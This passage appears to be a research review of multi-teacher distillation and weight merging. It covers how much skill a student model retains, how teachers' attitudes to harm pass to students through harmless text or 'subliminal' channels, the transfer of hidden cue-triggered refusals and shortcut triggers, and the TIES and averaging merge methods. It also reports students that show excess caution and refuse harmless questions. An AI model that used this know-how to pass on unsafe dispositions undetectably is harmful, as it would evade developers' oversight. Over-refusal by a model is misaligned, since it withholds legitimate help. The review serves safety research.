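With all three corrections, retention rose from 35.6% to 83.4%, but part of that rise came from generating four times as many responses per batch in the final run. That change alone lifted the plain method to 29.28 points, or 54% retention, and the corrections account for the rest. All of these results come from a single student model.

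Instruction following received one hundredth of the influence unintentionally, and the same could happen to a teacher trained for its values. For example, a safety teacher that declines dangerous requests in two sentences would supply very few tokens compared with a mathematics teacher that reasons for thousands.

### Why plain distillation sometimes works

The formula in Ma and colleagues' paper avoids this problem by dividing the loss on each response by the response's length, so a short answer counts as much as a long one. This may be one reason their plain method retained so much more. But their model was also ten times larger, and the two groups used different data, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause.

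How much a student retains also depends on tuning. In *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging*, Xie, Friedman and colleagues (2026) trained students of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters with two sets of three teachers, choosing the learning rate separately for every method, model and set of teachers. MOPD then retained between 96% and 99% in all eight combinations of model and teacher set. Ordinary fine-tuning on the teachers' correct answers matched MOPD to within about a percentage point, and for the 8-billion-parameter model it took between a fifteenth and a twenty-third of the computing time.

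The group also repeated the Open-MOPD comparison. Fine-tuning on correct teacher answers scored 32.1 and tuned on-policy distillation scored 32.6, compared with 32.5 for the teachers. They tuned on the same benchmarks they reported, which probably inflates both methods' scores, but the result suggests that much of the loss Gao and colleagues first observed was avoidable.

Forward KL on teacher-written text did about as well as reverse KL on student-written text in these experiments. This fits Zucchet and Linderman's finding that the two losses behave alike when student and teacher are close, since the teachers began as copies of the student and reinforcement learning had probably not moved them far.

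### Teachers that have moved further away

A student retains less from teachers with a different training history. In *No Pain, More Gain*, Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026) trained five teachers from one 4-billion-parameter model, using reinforcement learning for finance and instruction following, and supervised fine-tuning for medicine, law and tool use. With plain MOPD, the student retained 96% of the improvement in finance and 93% in instruction following, but only 25% in law and 4% in tool use. In medicine, it finished slightly below its starting score. Because the subjects differed along with the training method, the method may not explain all of the difference in retention.

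This probably happens for the same reason that reverse KL is slow to transfer unfamiliar behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a model trains on its own text and tends to stay close to its original behaviour. Fine-tuning on text from elsewhere can teach a model reasoning and phrasing that the student almost never produces.

To improve retention, Kim and colleagues merged the teachers before distilling. They built the starting student by adding a fifth of each teacher's task vector (its parameters minus those of the shared starting model) to the shared model. This raised average retention from 43% to 54%. They then continued merging during distillation. They tested the student after every 25 updates, and for each domain with retention of 60% or less, they added another 0.3 of the task vector from that domain's teacher. Average retention rose to 87%, and the student slightly outperformed the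 tool-use teacher on tool use.

The student retained 79% when the merges came before distillation, but only 23% when the same total amounts were added afterwards. Merging alone often lowered the student's scores at first, so a developer who judged it by its immediate effect might reject it.

*Branch and Consolidate* (Liang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem at the Chinese company Kuaishou, with six specialists trained by large-scale fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. Plain MOPD retained 30% of the specialists' average improvement, and adding Gao and colleagues' balancing raised this to 69%. On business tasks with tools, plain MOPD left the student 3.6 points worse than before distillation.

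Their own recipe starts from an average of the student and all six specialists. It trains mainly on prompts that a specialist answers correctly and the original student does not, and it gives every specialist equal weight. A frozen copy of this averaged model serves as an extra teacher on prompts the original student could already answer, which keeps the new student from drifting too far. This brought retention to 91%, and a short second stage aimed at the skills that still lagged raised it to 97%.

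The extra teacher follows a practice at NVIDIA. According to Liang and colleagues, the developers of Nemotron 3 Ultra used an earlier checkpoint of the student as a teacher in areas that no specialist covered. This can protect existing behaviour that no specialist was trained to preserve, provided the developer includes prompts that call for it.

The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a different way of handling drift, used for Kuaishou's coding model. The student first trains on text written by five expert models. During MOPD, training then ignores the rest of a response once the student's most probable tokens no longer overlap with the teacher's. The developers publish scores for the finished model but not for how much it kept of each expert. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes another option for teachers of different origin, in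 which the student learns only how specialised training changed each teacher's preferences.

### Larger teachers

Replacing a teacher with a more capable one can make the student worse. Ma and colleagues replaced their mathematics teacher with a 235-billion-parameter model that had a different training history. The new teacher's initial mismatch with the student was about five times larger. After distillation, the student's score was almost unchanged on one mathematics competition and 3 points lower on another. In a variant that compared the teacher's 64 most probable tokens, the student's mathematics scores fell below 1%.

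Xie and colleagues changed the size of all the teachers at once. They distilled 8-billion-parameter experts into a 1.7-billion-parameter student and measured its skills inside and outside the teachers' domains.

| Method and set of teachers | Retention of the teachers' improvement | Change on other benchmarks, in points |
|---|---|---|
| MOPD, mixed skills | 77% | −2.3 |
| MOPD, three kinds of agentic task | 73% | −3.3 |
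| Fine-tuning, mixed skills | 93% | −9.2 |
| Fine-tuning, three kinds of agentic task | 99% | −14.8 |

Fine-tuning on the larger teachers' text retained more of what they were meant to teach, but it did much more damage outside their domains. A developer who tested only those domains would prefer this method and miss the damage. This matters for values because much of a model's conduct falls outside the domains of its skill teachers.

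### How the choice of average changes the result

| Study | How the teachers were trained | Plain MOPD | Best result with MOPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | reinforcement learning | 94% | 99%, after a second round |
| Gao and colleagues | reinforcement learning | 36% | 83% |
| Xie and colleagues | reinforcement learning | 96–99%, after tuning | same |
| Kim and colleagues, 4-billion-parameter model | fine-tuning for three, reinforcement learning for two | 43% | 87% |
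| Liang and colleagues | fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 30% | 97% |

These percentages are calculated in two ways. Ma et al. and Kim et al. calculate retention in each domain and then average the results. The other three groups add up the improvements across domains before calculating retention, so a domain with a large improvement counts for more. With the second method, retention for Kim et al.'s best student would be 95% instead of 87%, because tool use alone accounts for almost half of its teachers' total improvement.

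An average can also hide how little a student kept from one teacher. If a student kept everything from nine teachers and nothing from a tenth, its average retention would still be 90%. Liang and colleagues' 97% average includes perception, where the student scored well above the specialist teacher. Without perception, the average is 90%, and in two of the remaining five domains the student kept about 85%. Retention was more uneven in a baseline run from *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), where a student kept 97% of the mathematics teacher's improvement on one competition but only 26% of the code teacher's improvement on a programming benchmark.

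### Teachers that contradict each other

The teachers in these studies have separate domains and mostly checkable answers, so the low disagreement between them doesn't show that teachers with opposed values would combine as easily.

Teachers can interfere with each other even when their domains are separate. In *Beyond Domain-Routed Supervision*, Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that mathematics and code combined well, but pairing medicine with either one lowered the student's medical scores below those of a student trained by the medical teacher alone. This happened even though each prompt had only one teacher, because all the updates change the same parameters and the medical updates opposed the others in many layers. Gao and colleagues measured disagreement in the teachers' probabilities, which may not reveal this kind of conflict, and two of their three domains were mathematics and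 code, which Tian and colleagues found compatible.

*The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning* (Men, Jin and colleagues, 2026) studies a case closer to a disagreement in which both sides are right. The researchers trained models in an artificial world where a planner makes items from ingredients. The planner could make wool from water, grass seed and a lamb, or from water and cotton seed by spinning. The student model had already learned one set of recipes when the researchers distilled one of two teachers into it. Both teachers solved every task, but only one used the student's recipes.

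Before distillation, the student solved 46% of medium-length tasks in the trained domain within eight attempts. Training on the teacher with the same recipes raised this to 51%, while training on the teacher with different recipes lowered it to 8%. The researchers attribute the drop to training that damaged the old procedure without fully establishing the new one. In further experiments with several teachers, compatible ways of planning combined well, but wholly conflicting ones caused severe forgetting. Opposed values might do less harm than opposed recipes, because one wrong step makes a recipe fail but doesn't do the same to advice. Still, the experiment shows that a student partway between two valid approaches can end up worse at both.

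In *DUET* (2026), an experiment on making a model behave as if it had never known the Harry Potter books, several teachers scored the same prompts. One version averaged the outputs of three teachers that differed only in whether their instruction to refuse was worded as a plain statement, a polite request or a strict order. The student did worse than with a single teacher, even though all three were instructed to refuse.

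Several researchers have designed remedies for conflict between teachers, and most of these favour whatever the teachers agree on. Tian and colleagues have a second teacher score the same text, then strengthen the signal where the two teachers agree and weaken it where they don't. This improved medical accuracy by 5.6 to 8.8 percentage points over plain MOPD. *Conflict-Aware Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation in Aligned Action Spaces for Cross-Game Generalization* (2026) concerns video games in which similar-looking screens call for opposite moves, such as steering towards platforms in one game and away from blocks in another. Its method gives less weight to teachers that conflict with the game the student is meant to learn. Such methods are sensible when the aim is a correct diagnosis or a high score. But if the teachers were five models with different values, a rule that weakens disputed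 signals would weaken a model's answer because the others disagreed with it.

Other methods depend on identifying which teacher is the expert. *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation* proposes letting all teachers score every token and, when they conflict, following the domain's own teacher only as far as this does not harm the others. *Distill What You Trust* uses no domain labels and gives more weight to the teachers whose preferences at that point in the text have changed most through specialised training. On mathematics, code and instruction following, this closed 91.5% or 98% of the performance gap between the initial student and the teachers when each question goes to the right one, depending on the training data. On the question about the ailing mother, though, training may have changed all five teachers' preferences about equally.

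No published experiment appears to have distilled teachers with opposed values on the same prompts, so nobody has measured how much of each a student would keep. The usual measure, average agreement across teachers, would also need to change. A student that always advised professional care would score 80% retention by agreeing completely with four of the five teachers and never with the fifth.

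## Whether a teacher's values pass to the student along with its skills

Developers may choose a teacher model for its skill at mathematics, but it also has dispositions that played no part in their choice, such as how readily it accepts a risk to other people. A student that imitates its solutions may acquire these too. Most experiments on this question use one teacher at a time. In these experiments, broad dispositions often pass to the student, even through harmless text, while behaviours that appear only in special situations pass much less reliably.

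### One model trained towards two attitudes to harm

In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) made two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B that differed in how they weighed practical goals against harm to people. They trained both on the same 22 unfinished statements, but with opposite endings. For example, when a change carried a 2% chance of injury, the harm-avoiding version learned to delay it until the risk was gone, while the harm-accepting version learned to treat 2% as low enough to proceed.

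In the ManagerBench benchmark, a model running an operation must choose between its goal and people's safety. The original model avoided harm in 50.6% of cases, the harm-avoiding version in 56.3% and the harm-accepting version in 24.9%. Both versions scored almost the same as the original on knowledge, science and instruction following.

All three models then answered the same science and reasoning questions. Tang and Yen kept about 7,000 questions that every model could answer correctly, and used only correct answers. The resulting text contained no harmful requests or refusals. They fine-tuned three smaller models on it, none of which shared the teacher's base model. The table shows how often each student avoided harm after this training. The last column gives the gap for a second set of teachers, made in the same way from Mistral-Small-3.2-24B.

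| Student | Before training | Original teacher | Harm-accepting teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher | Gap between the last two, in points | Gap with Mistral teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3% | 45.6% | 31.0% | 58.7% | 27.7 | 13.5 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 24.1% | 44.7% | 28.1% | 51.5% | 23.5 | 0.3 |
| Ministral-8B | 14.0% | 25.0% | 18.9% | 34.2% | 15.2 | 6.0 |

With the Qwen teachers, every student shifted towards its teacher's disposition compared with the student of the original model. Tang and Yen call this imprinting. In one test case, a delivery company could halve its delivery times by accepting a 5% chance of minor injuries to pedestrians. Two Granite students listed much the same benefits and risks, but the harm-accepting teacher's student chose the faster routes and the harm-avoiding teacher's student chose the safer ones.

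The gaps of 27.7 and 23.5 points each come from a single training run. Two more runs with different random seeds gave 18.7 and 23.2 points for the Qwen student, and 18.6 and 16.7 for Granite. The averages over all three runs, 23.2 and 19.6 points, are about three quarters and three fifths of the gap between the teachers. The Mistral teachers differed from each other by 26.8 points but had less effect on the students, and almost none on Granite, for reasons the study did not establish.

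The original Qwen model had no special training about harm, yet it raised harm avoidance by 10 to 21 points in all three students. The original Mistral model lowered it by about 9 points in the Qwen student. A developer who chose between these two teachers for their science skills would have changed the student's harm avoidance without intending to.

The students inherited something narrower than general safety. The harm-avoiding teacher's students also became more reluctant to pursue a goal when only property was at stake, so part of the change was excess caution. On two other benchmarks, their willingness to comply with harmful requests did not consistently follow the teacher's disposition.

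Later safety training reduced the difference but did not remove it. The researchers trained some students to prefer safer responses, which raised harm avoidance in all of them. The harm-accepting teacher's students still scored lower than the original teacher's, by 13 points for Qwen and 7 for Granite.

### When the teacher only scores the student's text

Tang and Yen also tested on-policy distillation, which most of the 2026 systems use. A Qwen teacher scored the students' own answers under reverse KL. Averaged over three runs, the Qwen student avoided harm in 28.4% of cases with the harm-accepting teacher and 35.8% with the harm-avoiding one. The Granite student avoided harm in 33.4% and 42.5% of cases, respectively.

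These gaps are less than half as large as those from teacher-written text, but the learning rate was also ten times lower, so the method may not be the cause. With reverse KL, the student learns little about outputs that it almost never writes. An attitude to risk may still pass to the student because it can affect choices between ordinary words that the student already uses.

Granite's accuracy on science questions fell below its starting level in all nine of these runs, partly because more of its answers ran too long or lacked a readable final choice. It took on some of the teacher's disposition but showed no measurable gain in the skill it was supposed to learn.

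Other evidence favours on-policy distillation as a way to transfer safety. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) describes distilling a 1.7-billion-parameter model, pretrained with safety in mind, into a student of the same size with ordinary pretraining. On-policy distillation brought the student's resistance to harmful prompts close to the teacher's. Training on text the teacher generated worked less well, and could leave the student less robust than ordinary safety training.

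### The tokens on which the teachers diverge

To find out how a correct science answer could pass on an attitude toward harm, Tang and Yen gave both Qwen teachers the same partial answer and recorded each one's most probable next token. They called a token in the answer a divergence token if the teacher that wrote the answer predicted it and the other teacher predicted a different one. About 2% of tokens met this definition.

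Most of these tokens look unremarkable. The word "how" was a divergence token in 35% of its occurrences in the harm-accepting teacher's answers and in none of its occurrences in the other teacher's. None of the forty most frequent divergence tokens for either teacher relates to harm or safety, and a developer who searched the training text for objectionable content would find nothing to remove.

The researchers then trained new students without using the divergence tokens in the loss. Granite's gap fell from 23.5 to 9.5 points and the Qwen student's from 27.7 to 19.6. Leaving out the same number of other tokens reduced neither gap by more than a point. Granite's result is well below all three of its ordinary runs, so the divergence tokens probably transmit much of the disposition there. The Qwen result is less convincing, because one of its ordinary runs had a gap of only 18.7 points. Schrodi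 and colleagues had earlier used the same method to remove most of the transfer when students trained on lists of numbers instead of worked answers.

Paraphrasing the answers did not filter out the teachers' values either. Tang and Yen had each of the three untrained student models rewrite the teachers' answers, and in all nine combinations of rewriter and student, the harm-avoiding teacher's student remained the more cautious. The results also depended on which model did the rewriting. The original teacher's answers lowered the Qwen student's harm avoidance by 14.5 points when Ministral had rewritten them and raised it by 18.6 points when Granite had.

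### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A teacher's worked answers include reasoning, which might carry traces of its attitudes. Cloud and colleagues found that traits can pass even through text with no related content, and called this subliminal learning. In a typical experiment, researchers instruct a teacher to love a certain colour and ask it for lists of numbers. A student trained on those numbers, without the instruction, becomes more likely to name that colour as its favourite.

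*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) traces the effect to a single direction in the teacher's internal activity, a fixed pattern that can be stronger or weaker. Removing this pattern while the teacher wrote the data eliminated nearly all the transfer. Adding it to a teacher that had received no instruction produced the trait in the student.

Subliminal learning has been most reliable when teacher and student share a base model. Imprinting did not require a shared base model, but most multi-teacher systems have one anyway, because their teachers and student are checkpoints of the same model.

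König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, measured how much of a teacher's weakened safety passes to a student through harmless data. They suppressed refusals in two 7-billion-parameter teachers to five different degrees, then trained students, each the same model as its teacher, on the teacher's answers to harmless prompts. At the strongest setting, the Qwen2.5 teacher complied with 92% of harmful requests and its student with 60%, compared with 6% for a student of the unaltered teacher. The student took on 61% of the teacher's change, and Qwen2.5 students at milder settings still took on about a third.

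Llama-2 was slower to pick up its teacher's compliance with harmful requests. When the teacher complied with 45% of them, the student complied with only 5%. Beyond that point, the student picked up 25% to 32% of the change in the teacher's compliance. Each figure comes from 100 test prompts, so the smaller differences are uncertain, but the two student models clearly behaved differently. How much of a teacher's disposition survives may therefore depend on the student, ranging from none of it to most of it.

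The student may also acquire a trait close to the teacher's instead of the trait itself. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, gave teachers preferences for particular colours, animals and cities, and tracked the student's probability of naming each of 30 alternatives. In 75% of 900 cases, another answer gained more than the one the teacher preferred. When the teacher preferred vermilion, the log-probability of "red" rose by 10.89 nats and that of "vermilion" by only 0.16. Related shades of red all rose together early in training, but "red" and "scarlet" later pulled ahead.

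Nobody has tested whether values behave like colours, but if they do, a distinctive value could become a similar, more common one in the student. For example, if a teacher has a particular religious view of what children owe their parents, the student might learn only a general respect for family.

Zhao and Zhong also instructed single teachers to love two colours at once. They called a pair opposed if the two instructions pushed the model's internal activity in roughly opposite directions. In 58% of opposed pairs, the student was more likely than a control to name one colour and less likely to name the other. This happened in only 22% of pairs with similar directions. A student may drop one of two conflicting traits even when its teacher has both.

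### Behaviours that appear only in special situations

A general disposition can affect word choices throughout a model's text, while a rule for one unusual situation may not affect them until that situation arises. This difference seems to determine which kind of training passes each to a student.

Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, compared two hidden properties of teachers: knowledge gained by training on a benchmark, and a conditional behaviour in which the teacher almost always refused requests when a hidden cue was present and behaved normally otherwise. Students trained either on text sampled from the teacher or on its full probabilities, using general instructions that did not demonstrate the behaviour.

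Students gained the benchmark knowledge from both sampled text and full probabilities, with accuracy on difficult science questions rising by an average of 4.8 points in each case. The conditional behaviour, refusing requests that contain a cue, hardly passed through sampled text, and no student trained that way refused more than 3% of such requests. Four students trained on full probabilities refused between 19% and 85.5%. This is probably because full probabilities show how likely the teacher was to refuse even when it did not, whereas sampled text shows only the words it produced.

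Many behaviours that developers want are also conditional. A model should refuse to help build a weapon, but its ordinary coding answers may not show that it would. The same could be true of a minority value that affects advice on only one subject. A developer who uses sampled text to transfer such a behaviour probably needs to include prompts that elicit it.

Ordinary safety traits don't all change together either. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared models distilled from reasoning teachers with similar models trained only to follow instructions.

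| Behaviour | Instruction-following models | Distilled models |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score, neutral instructions | 17.7% | 20.3% |
| Stereotyped responses, neutral instructions | 4.9% | 10.5% |
| Personal data leaked after examples encouraging it | 96.5% | 49.7% |
| Refusals of harmless ethical questions | 0.5% | 32.0% |
| Refusals of questions about events after the models' training | 24.5% | 8.2% |

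Privacy improved while stereotyping doubled, and the models refused too often on one kind of question and too rarely on another. A single safety score would hide these opposite changes. The comparison does not include the teachers, so it cannot show whether the students copied these behaviours or developed them because of the new training.

*Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (Shubham, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) suggests why a student might match its teacher on ordinary tasks but not on truthfulness or ethics. The training text may contain few examples of truthful or ethical behaviour, and a small student may favour the patterns it sees most often.

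But distillation can also pass on a teacher's peculiarities. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2026), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, trained more than 4,000 small image, audio and language models. Where students clearly became more like their teachers, agreement increased more on the teachers' mistakes than on their correct answers. This may be partly because independently trained models already agree on most correct answers, which leaves little room for an increase.

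### What follows for several teachers

If a student can pick up an attitude to harm from science answers, then sending each prompt to a specialist teacher may not confine that teacher's values to its subject. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (Li, Kong and colleagues, 2026) tested the same question directly for skills. It distilled two teachers into one small student, one better at mathematics and the other better at science, code and instruction following.

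The student moved towards whichever teacher supplied more of its training, even on subjects that teacher had not been assigned. When the teacher that was better at mathematics taught that subject, giving it a larger share of the prompts lowered the student's science, code and instruction-following scores towards that teacher's own. The researchers then swapped the teachers' subjects, so that the other teacher taught only mathematics. Giving that teacher more mathematics prompts raised the same three scores.

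Teachers that shared the student's base model influenced the student more. In one test, adding prompts for a mathematics expert with a different base made the student worse at mathematics, because those prompts displaced training from a science teacher that shared the student's base and was also good at mathematics. Li, Kong and colleagues warn that routing "should not be treated as a strict capability or safety boundary".

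Together with the single-teacher studies, this suggests that the values of the teacher that supplies most of the training may spread to topics outside its domain. In the 2026 systems, that will often be the teacher chosen for mathematics or code, since long solutions can supply nearly all of the tokens. If its training had also made it favour individual choice over family duty, the student might lean towards professional care for the ailing mother, even if a different teacher had handled every question about families. This is an inference, because the two-teacher experiment measured skills and the experiments on dispositions mostly used one teacher.

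The closest direct test is another experiment by Tang and Yen, who mixed science answers from the harm-accepting teacher with answers from the original model. Each question had an answer from only one of the two models.

| Share of answers from the harm-accepting teacher | Harm avoidance, Qwen2.5-7B | Harm avoidance, Granite-4.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 31.0% | 28.1% |
| 75% | 39.3% | 35.3% |
| 50% | 47.4% | 38.2% |
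| 25% | 49.2% | 46.5% |
| 0% | 45.6% | 44.7% |

When the harm-accepting teacher supplied three quarters of the answers, it made both students significantly less cautious than the original model alone did. When it supplied one quarter, it had no detectable effect. The experiment is too imprecise to show whether a teacher with a small share loses its influence altogether or keeps influence in proportion to its share. Proportional influence would lower harm avoidance by only about 4 points at one quarter of the answers, and changing the random seed alone sometimes moved it by as much as 9.

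It also paired a teacher whose disposition had been altered with an ordinary model, and both answered the same kind of question. No published experiment appears to have given teachers with opposed values separate subjects and then tested the student on a third. Tang and Yen's two versions would suit such a test. One could teach mathematics and the other science, with the share of each subject varied between runs. If routing confined a teacher's values to its subject, the student's harm avoidance would not depend on how much mathematics it had studied.

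## What survives when model weights are averaged

When model weights are merged, what survives depends on how many models changed a given parameter, in which direction and by how much. Most merging experiments test skills, but several test refusals, social bias or personality, which are closer to values.

### Averages and task vectors

*Merge and Conquer* (2026), which uses merging to add languages to a model, gives the usual definition. If θ₁ to θₙ are the parameters of the component models, and w₁ to wₙ are weights that add up to one, then

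θ(merged) = w₁θ₁ + … + wₙθₙ

Equal weights give the simple average. The same calculation can start from task vectors, which record how far each model has moved from the base model they share. Task arithmetic adds up the task vectors τ₁ to τₙ, multiplies the sum by a single number λ, and adds the result to the base model θ₀:

θ(merged) = θ₀ + λ(τ₁ + … + τₙ)

With λ = 1/n, this is the simple average again.

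Suppose one of five component models raised a parameter by 0.5 and the other four left it alone. The average rises by 0.1, so a fifth of the change survives. If all five models raised the parameter by 0.5, the average rises by 0.5 and the whole change survives. Multiplying the summed changes by a larger λ does not alter this five-to-one ratio. *TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) recommends a λ of 0.4 for developers who have no data for tuning it. With five models, the lone change then becomes 0.2, while the shared one becomes 1.0, twice what any of the models had learned. Raising λ to preserve more of one model's change therefore also exaggerates the changes that the models share.

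Reducing a parameter change to a fifth of its size does not necessarily reduce its effect on behaviour to a fifth. If the models' parameters are close, their logits change roughly in proportion to their parameters, so averaging the parameters approximates averaging the logits. Averaging the logits gives the geometric mean of the models' probabilities. To the extent that this approximation holds, merging favours a confident majority in the same way as distillation with reverse KL.

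### Why the models need a common origin

Models need a common base for weight averaging because the neurons in a layer have no fixed order. Swapping two neurons along with their connections changes the positions of the parameters but not the network's outputs. Two networks trained from scratch will almost certainly arrange their neurons differently.

Yadav and colleagues summarise earlier experiments in which networks that shared part of their training could be averaged without losing accuracy, whereas accuracy could collapse if the networks had been trained entirely separately. Copies of one base model start with their neurons in the same order, and fine-tuning usually leaves their weights close together. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, note that researchers have tried rearranging the neurons of unrelated networks before averaging them, with only moderate success.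 Five copies of one base model, each trained on a different community's judgements, would share part of their training, unlike models that different companies trained from scratch.

### A vote on each parameter

Averaging also lets opposing changes cancel. Yadav and colleagues designed TIES to prevent this. It has three steps:

1. Trim: in each task vector, keep only the largest changes (the top 20% in the standard recipe) and reset the rest to zero.
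2. Elect a sign: for each parameter, add up the remaining changes and adopt the sign of the total.
3. Merge: average only the changes that have this sign, ignoring opposing changes and zeros.

The method then scales the result by λ and adds it to the base model, as in task arithmetic. Trimming hardly affected individual models' performance in Yadav and colleagues' tests. *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?* (2024) describes some of the parameter changes from fine-tuning as noise.

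The table shows what happens to one parameter if every change in it survives trimming and λ is 1.

| Changes made by the five models | Simple average | TIES |
|---|---|---|
| +0.2, +0.3, +0.2, +0.3, −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.25 |
| +0.2, +0.3, +0.2, +0.3, −1.2 | −0.04 | −1.2 |
| 0, 0, 0, 0, −0.5 | −0.1 | −0.5 |

In the first row, the positive changes total 1.0 and the only negative change is −0.5, so TIES discards the negative change and averages the other four. In the second row, the fifth model's change of −1.2 is larger in magnitude than the other four combined, so TIES chooses the negative sign and discards those four. A model that trained for longer or at a higher learning rate may therefore override several others simply because its weights changed more.

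In the last row, no other model's change opposes the fifth model's, so TIES keeps that change in full, whereas simple averaging would have divided it by five. TIES therefore suits a skill that only one model has, provided the skill depends on parameters the other models barely changed. But opposite answers to the question about the ailing mother might require opposite changes to the same parameters, and TIES would then discard one side's changes entirely.

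TIES improves the merging of skills. Separately fine-tuned versions of the language model T5-large scored an average of 88.8% on their own tasks. Simply averaging their weights gave 59.6%, task arithmetic 73.3% and TIES 76.9%. Yadav and colleagues also found that the share of parameters with conflicting signs kept growing as they increased the number of models from 2 to 11. Some conflicts appeared even between models fine-tuned for the same task, so opposite signs do not always reflect a difference in behaviour.

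### Shortcuts, biases and memorised text

In *Fuse to Forget*, Zaman, Choshen and Srivastava (2023) directly tested whether averaging keeps what models share and loses the rest. They trained copies of BERT, a small language model, to judge whether film reviews were positive. In part of the training data, they inserted special tokens and set the label by a simple rule about them, such as which of two tokens came last. Each copy learned the ordinary task and its own shortcut, which it applied with more than 95% accuracy.

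When the researchers averaged six of these copies, accuracy on examples that depended on a shortcut fell to about chance for all six shortcuts. The merged model did slightly better than the copies on ordinary reviews. Unshared shortcuts disappeared even when only two models were averaged with equal weight.

The researchers also trained two copies that shared one shortcut and each had another of their own. The average of the two kept the shared shortcut, with a small drop in accuracy, and lost the others. So a shortcut could survive as well as a real skill if both models had it. A single BERT trained on all the data together learned most of the shortcuts, so limited capacity does not explain the losses either.

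Zaman and colleagues also tested social bias. They trained one classifier on tweets in which young authors had written 80% of the positive examples, and another on tweets in which men had. They measured bias as the difference between groups in how often the classifier correctly recognised each label. Averaging reduced the age gap by 68%, from 0.088 to 0.028, while accuracy fell only from 87.7% to 87.1%. It reduced the gender gap by 47%, from 0.081 to 0.043.

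These two figures come from different mixtures because the researchers chose the weights separately for each bias. In the mixture behind the 68% figure, the age-biased model had only 30% of the weight. The age bias fell to about 32% of its original level, roughly in line with that weight, whereas the shortcuts vanished.

Memorised text fell between these two cases. The researchers fine-tuned three copies of GPT-2 on news articles, some common to all three and some unique to each. On their memorisation scale, the original GPT-2 scores 1.00 and lower scores mean more memorisation. Each copy scored 0.22 on its own articles. The merged model scored 0.24 on the common articles but about 0.66 on the unique ones. Measured by distance from 1.00, it retained 97% of the memorisation for common articles and 44% for unique ones.

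When Ma and colleagues averaged three teachers, the resulting model retained 33% of the teachers' improvement in skills, close to what dividing by three would give. But the shortcuts show that a behaviour may not appear at all when averaging leaves only a fraction of the parameter change that produced it.

Zaman and colleagues present this forgetting as useful. A developer can reduce a bias without labelling anyone's age or gender, or split private data among several models so that the merged one retains less of it. The same process would weaken a good behavior that only one model had learned, such as refusing a particular kind of dangerous request, and would leave in place any bias that all the models shared. The experiments used small models and plain averaging, so the exact numbers may not carry over to current systems.

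### How the loss grows with the number of models

Chen and Kwok (2024), in *Pareto Merging*, report merges of two and of eight image classifiers built on the same base. On its own, one of the classifiers recognised types of landscape in satellite images with 96.1% accuracy. Merging by task arithmetic reduced this to 91.2% with two models and 66.7% with eight. A method that uses unlabelled images to tune each model's weight in the merge lost less accuracy, scoring 93.6% with two models and 79.2% with eight.

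*Stay Unique, Stay Efficient* (Guo, Yu and colleagues, 2025) allows a similar comparison between merging six models and merging eight. Adding the last two models lowered average accuracy on the original six tasks by 6.2 points under task arithmetic but by only 0.8 points under TIES.

When Guo and colleagues averaged the weights of eight classifiers, mean accuracy fell from 90.7% to 65.8%, and the losses were uneven across tasks. Accuracy fell from 99.7% to 87.6% on handwritten digits but from 98.7% to 52.8% on traffic signs, even though all eight models counted equally in the average. With a larger base model, mean accuracy fell less, from 94.3% to 79.6%. Merging only two models could still cause a significant drop, even when both recognized digits.

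Merging more models can add noise even when the added models bring no new goal. In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) trained several versions each of a helpful, an honest and a harmless model, varying only the training settings, and merged 3, 6, 9 or 12 of them. Filtering out unusual parameter changes helped more as the number of merged models grew. They conclude that errors from the preference data accumulate as models are added.

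### Models trained for different rewards

Rame and colleagues proposed merging models to serve people who want different things. They train one copy of a model for each reward, then average the copies' weights in proportions chosen to suit the user. They call the merged models rewarded soups. A developer can try many proportions without further training, whereas reinforcement learning on a weighted sum of the rewards needs a new run for each weighting.

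In one experiment, two copies of LLaMA-7B were trained to summarise news, one for completeness and the other for factual accuracy, and their weights were then averaged in different proportions. Sending each request at random to one of the two copies would give average scores on a straight line between the two copies' scores, so a merged model that scored below this line would be worse than not merging. The merged models scored above it, in this experiment and in the others with language models.

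The merged models also came close to the models trained directly on weighted rewards. Rame and colleagues compared the two sets using an area measure, on which a smaller area means better trade-offs. Direct training did better on news summaries, scoring 0.340 against 0.367 for merging. On summaries of Reddit posts, merging was marginally ahead, at 1.176 against 1.186.

Rewarded soups therefore did not perform poorly at intermediate weightings in these tests, but the rewards were not strongly opposed. A summary, for example, can be both complete and accurate. In several of the other tasks, both reward models scored answers on adequacy and differed mainly in how their developers had built them.

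When Chen and Kwok averaged the weights of two image classifiers, one for satellite images and one for traffic signs, the intermediate mixes did give much worse combinations of accuracy on the two tasks than their own method. They therefore dropped averaging from later comparisons. The mixes probably did worse because an equal average halves each model's changes, while task arithmetic can keep more than half of both. This result concerns skills, so it shows that intermediate mixes can perform poorly even without a conflict of values.

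### A helpful model merged with a harmless one

Helpfulness and harmlessness can conflict much more sharply. *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a Llama-3 model that initially gave harmless answers to 46.7% of test prompts. Safety training raised this to 90.4%, but the model then won only 35.9% of helpfulness comparisons, compared with 50% for the starting model. Training for helpfulness raised the win rate to 68.3% but lowered the harmless rate to 30.0%. Huang and colleagues class merging among the methods that can only choose a compromise on a fixed Pareto front, the set of trade-offs where improving one goal worsens the other.

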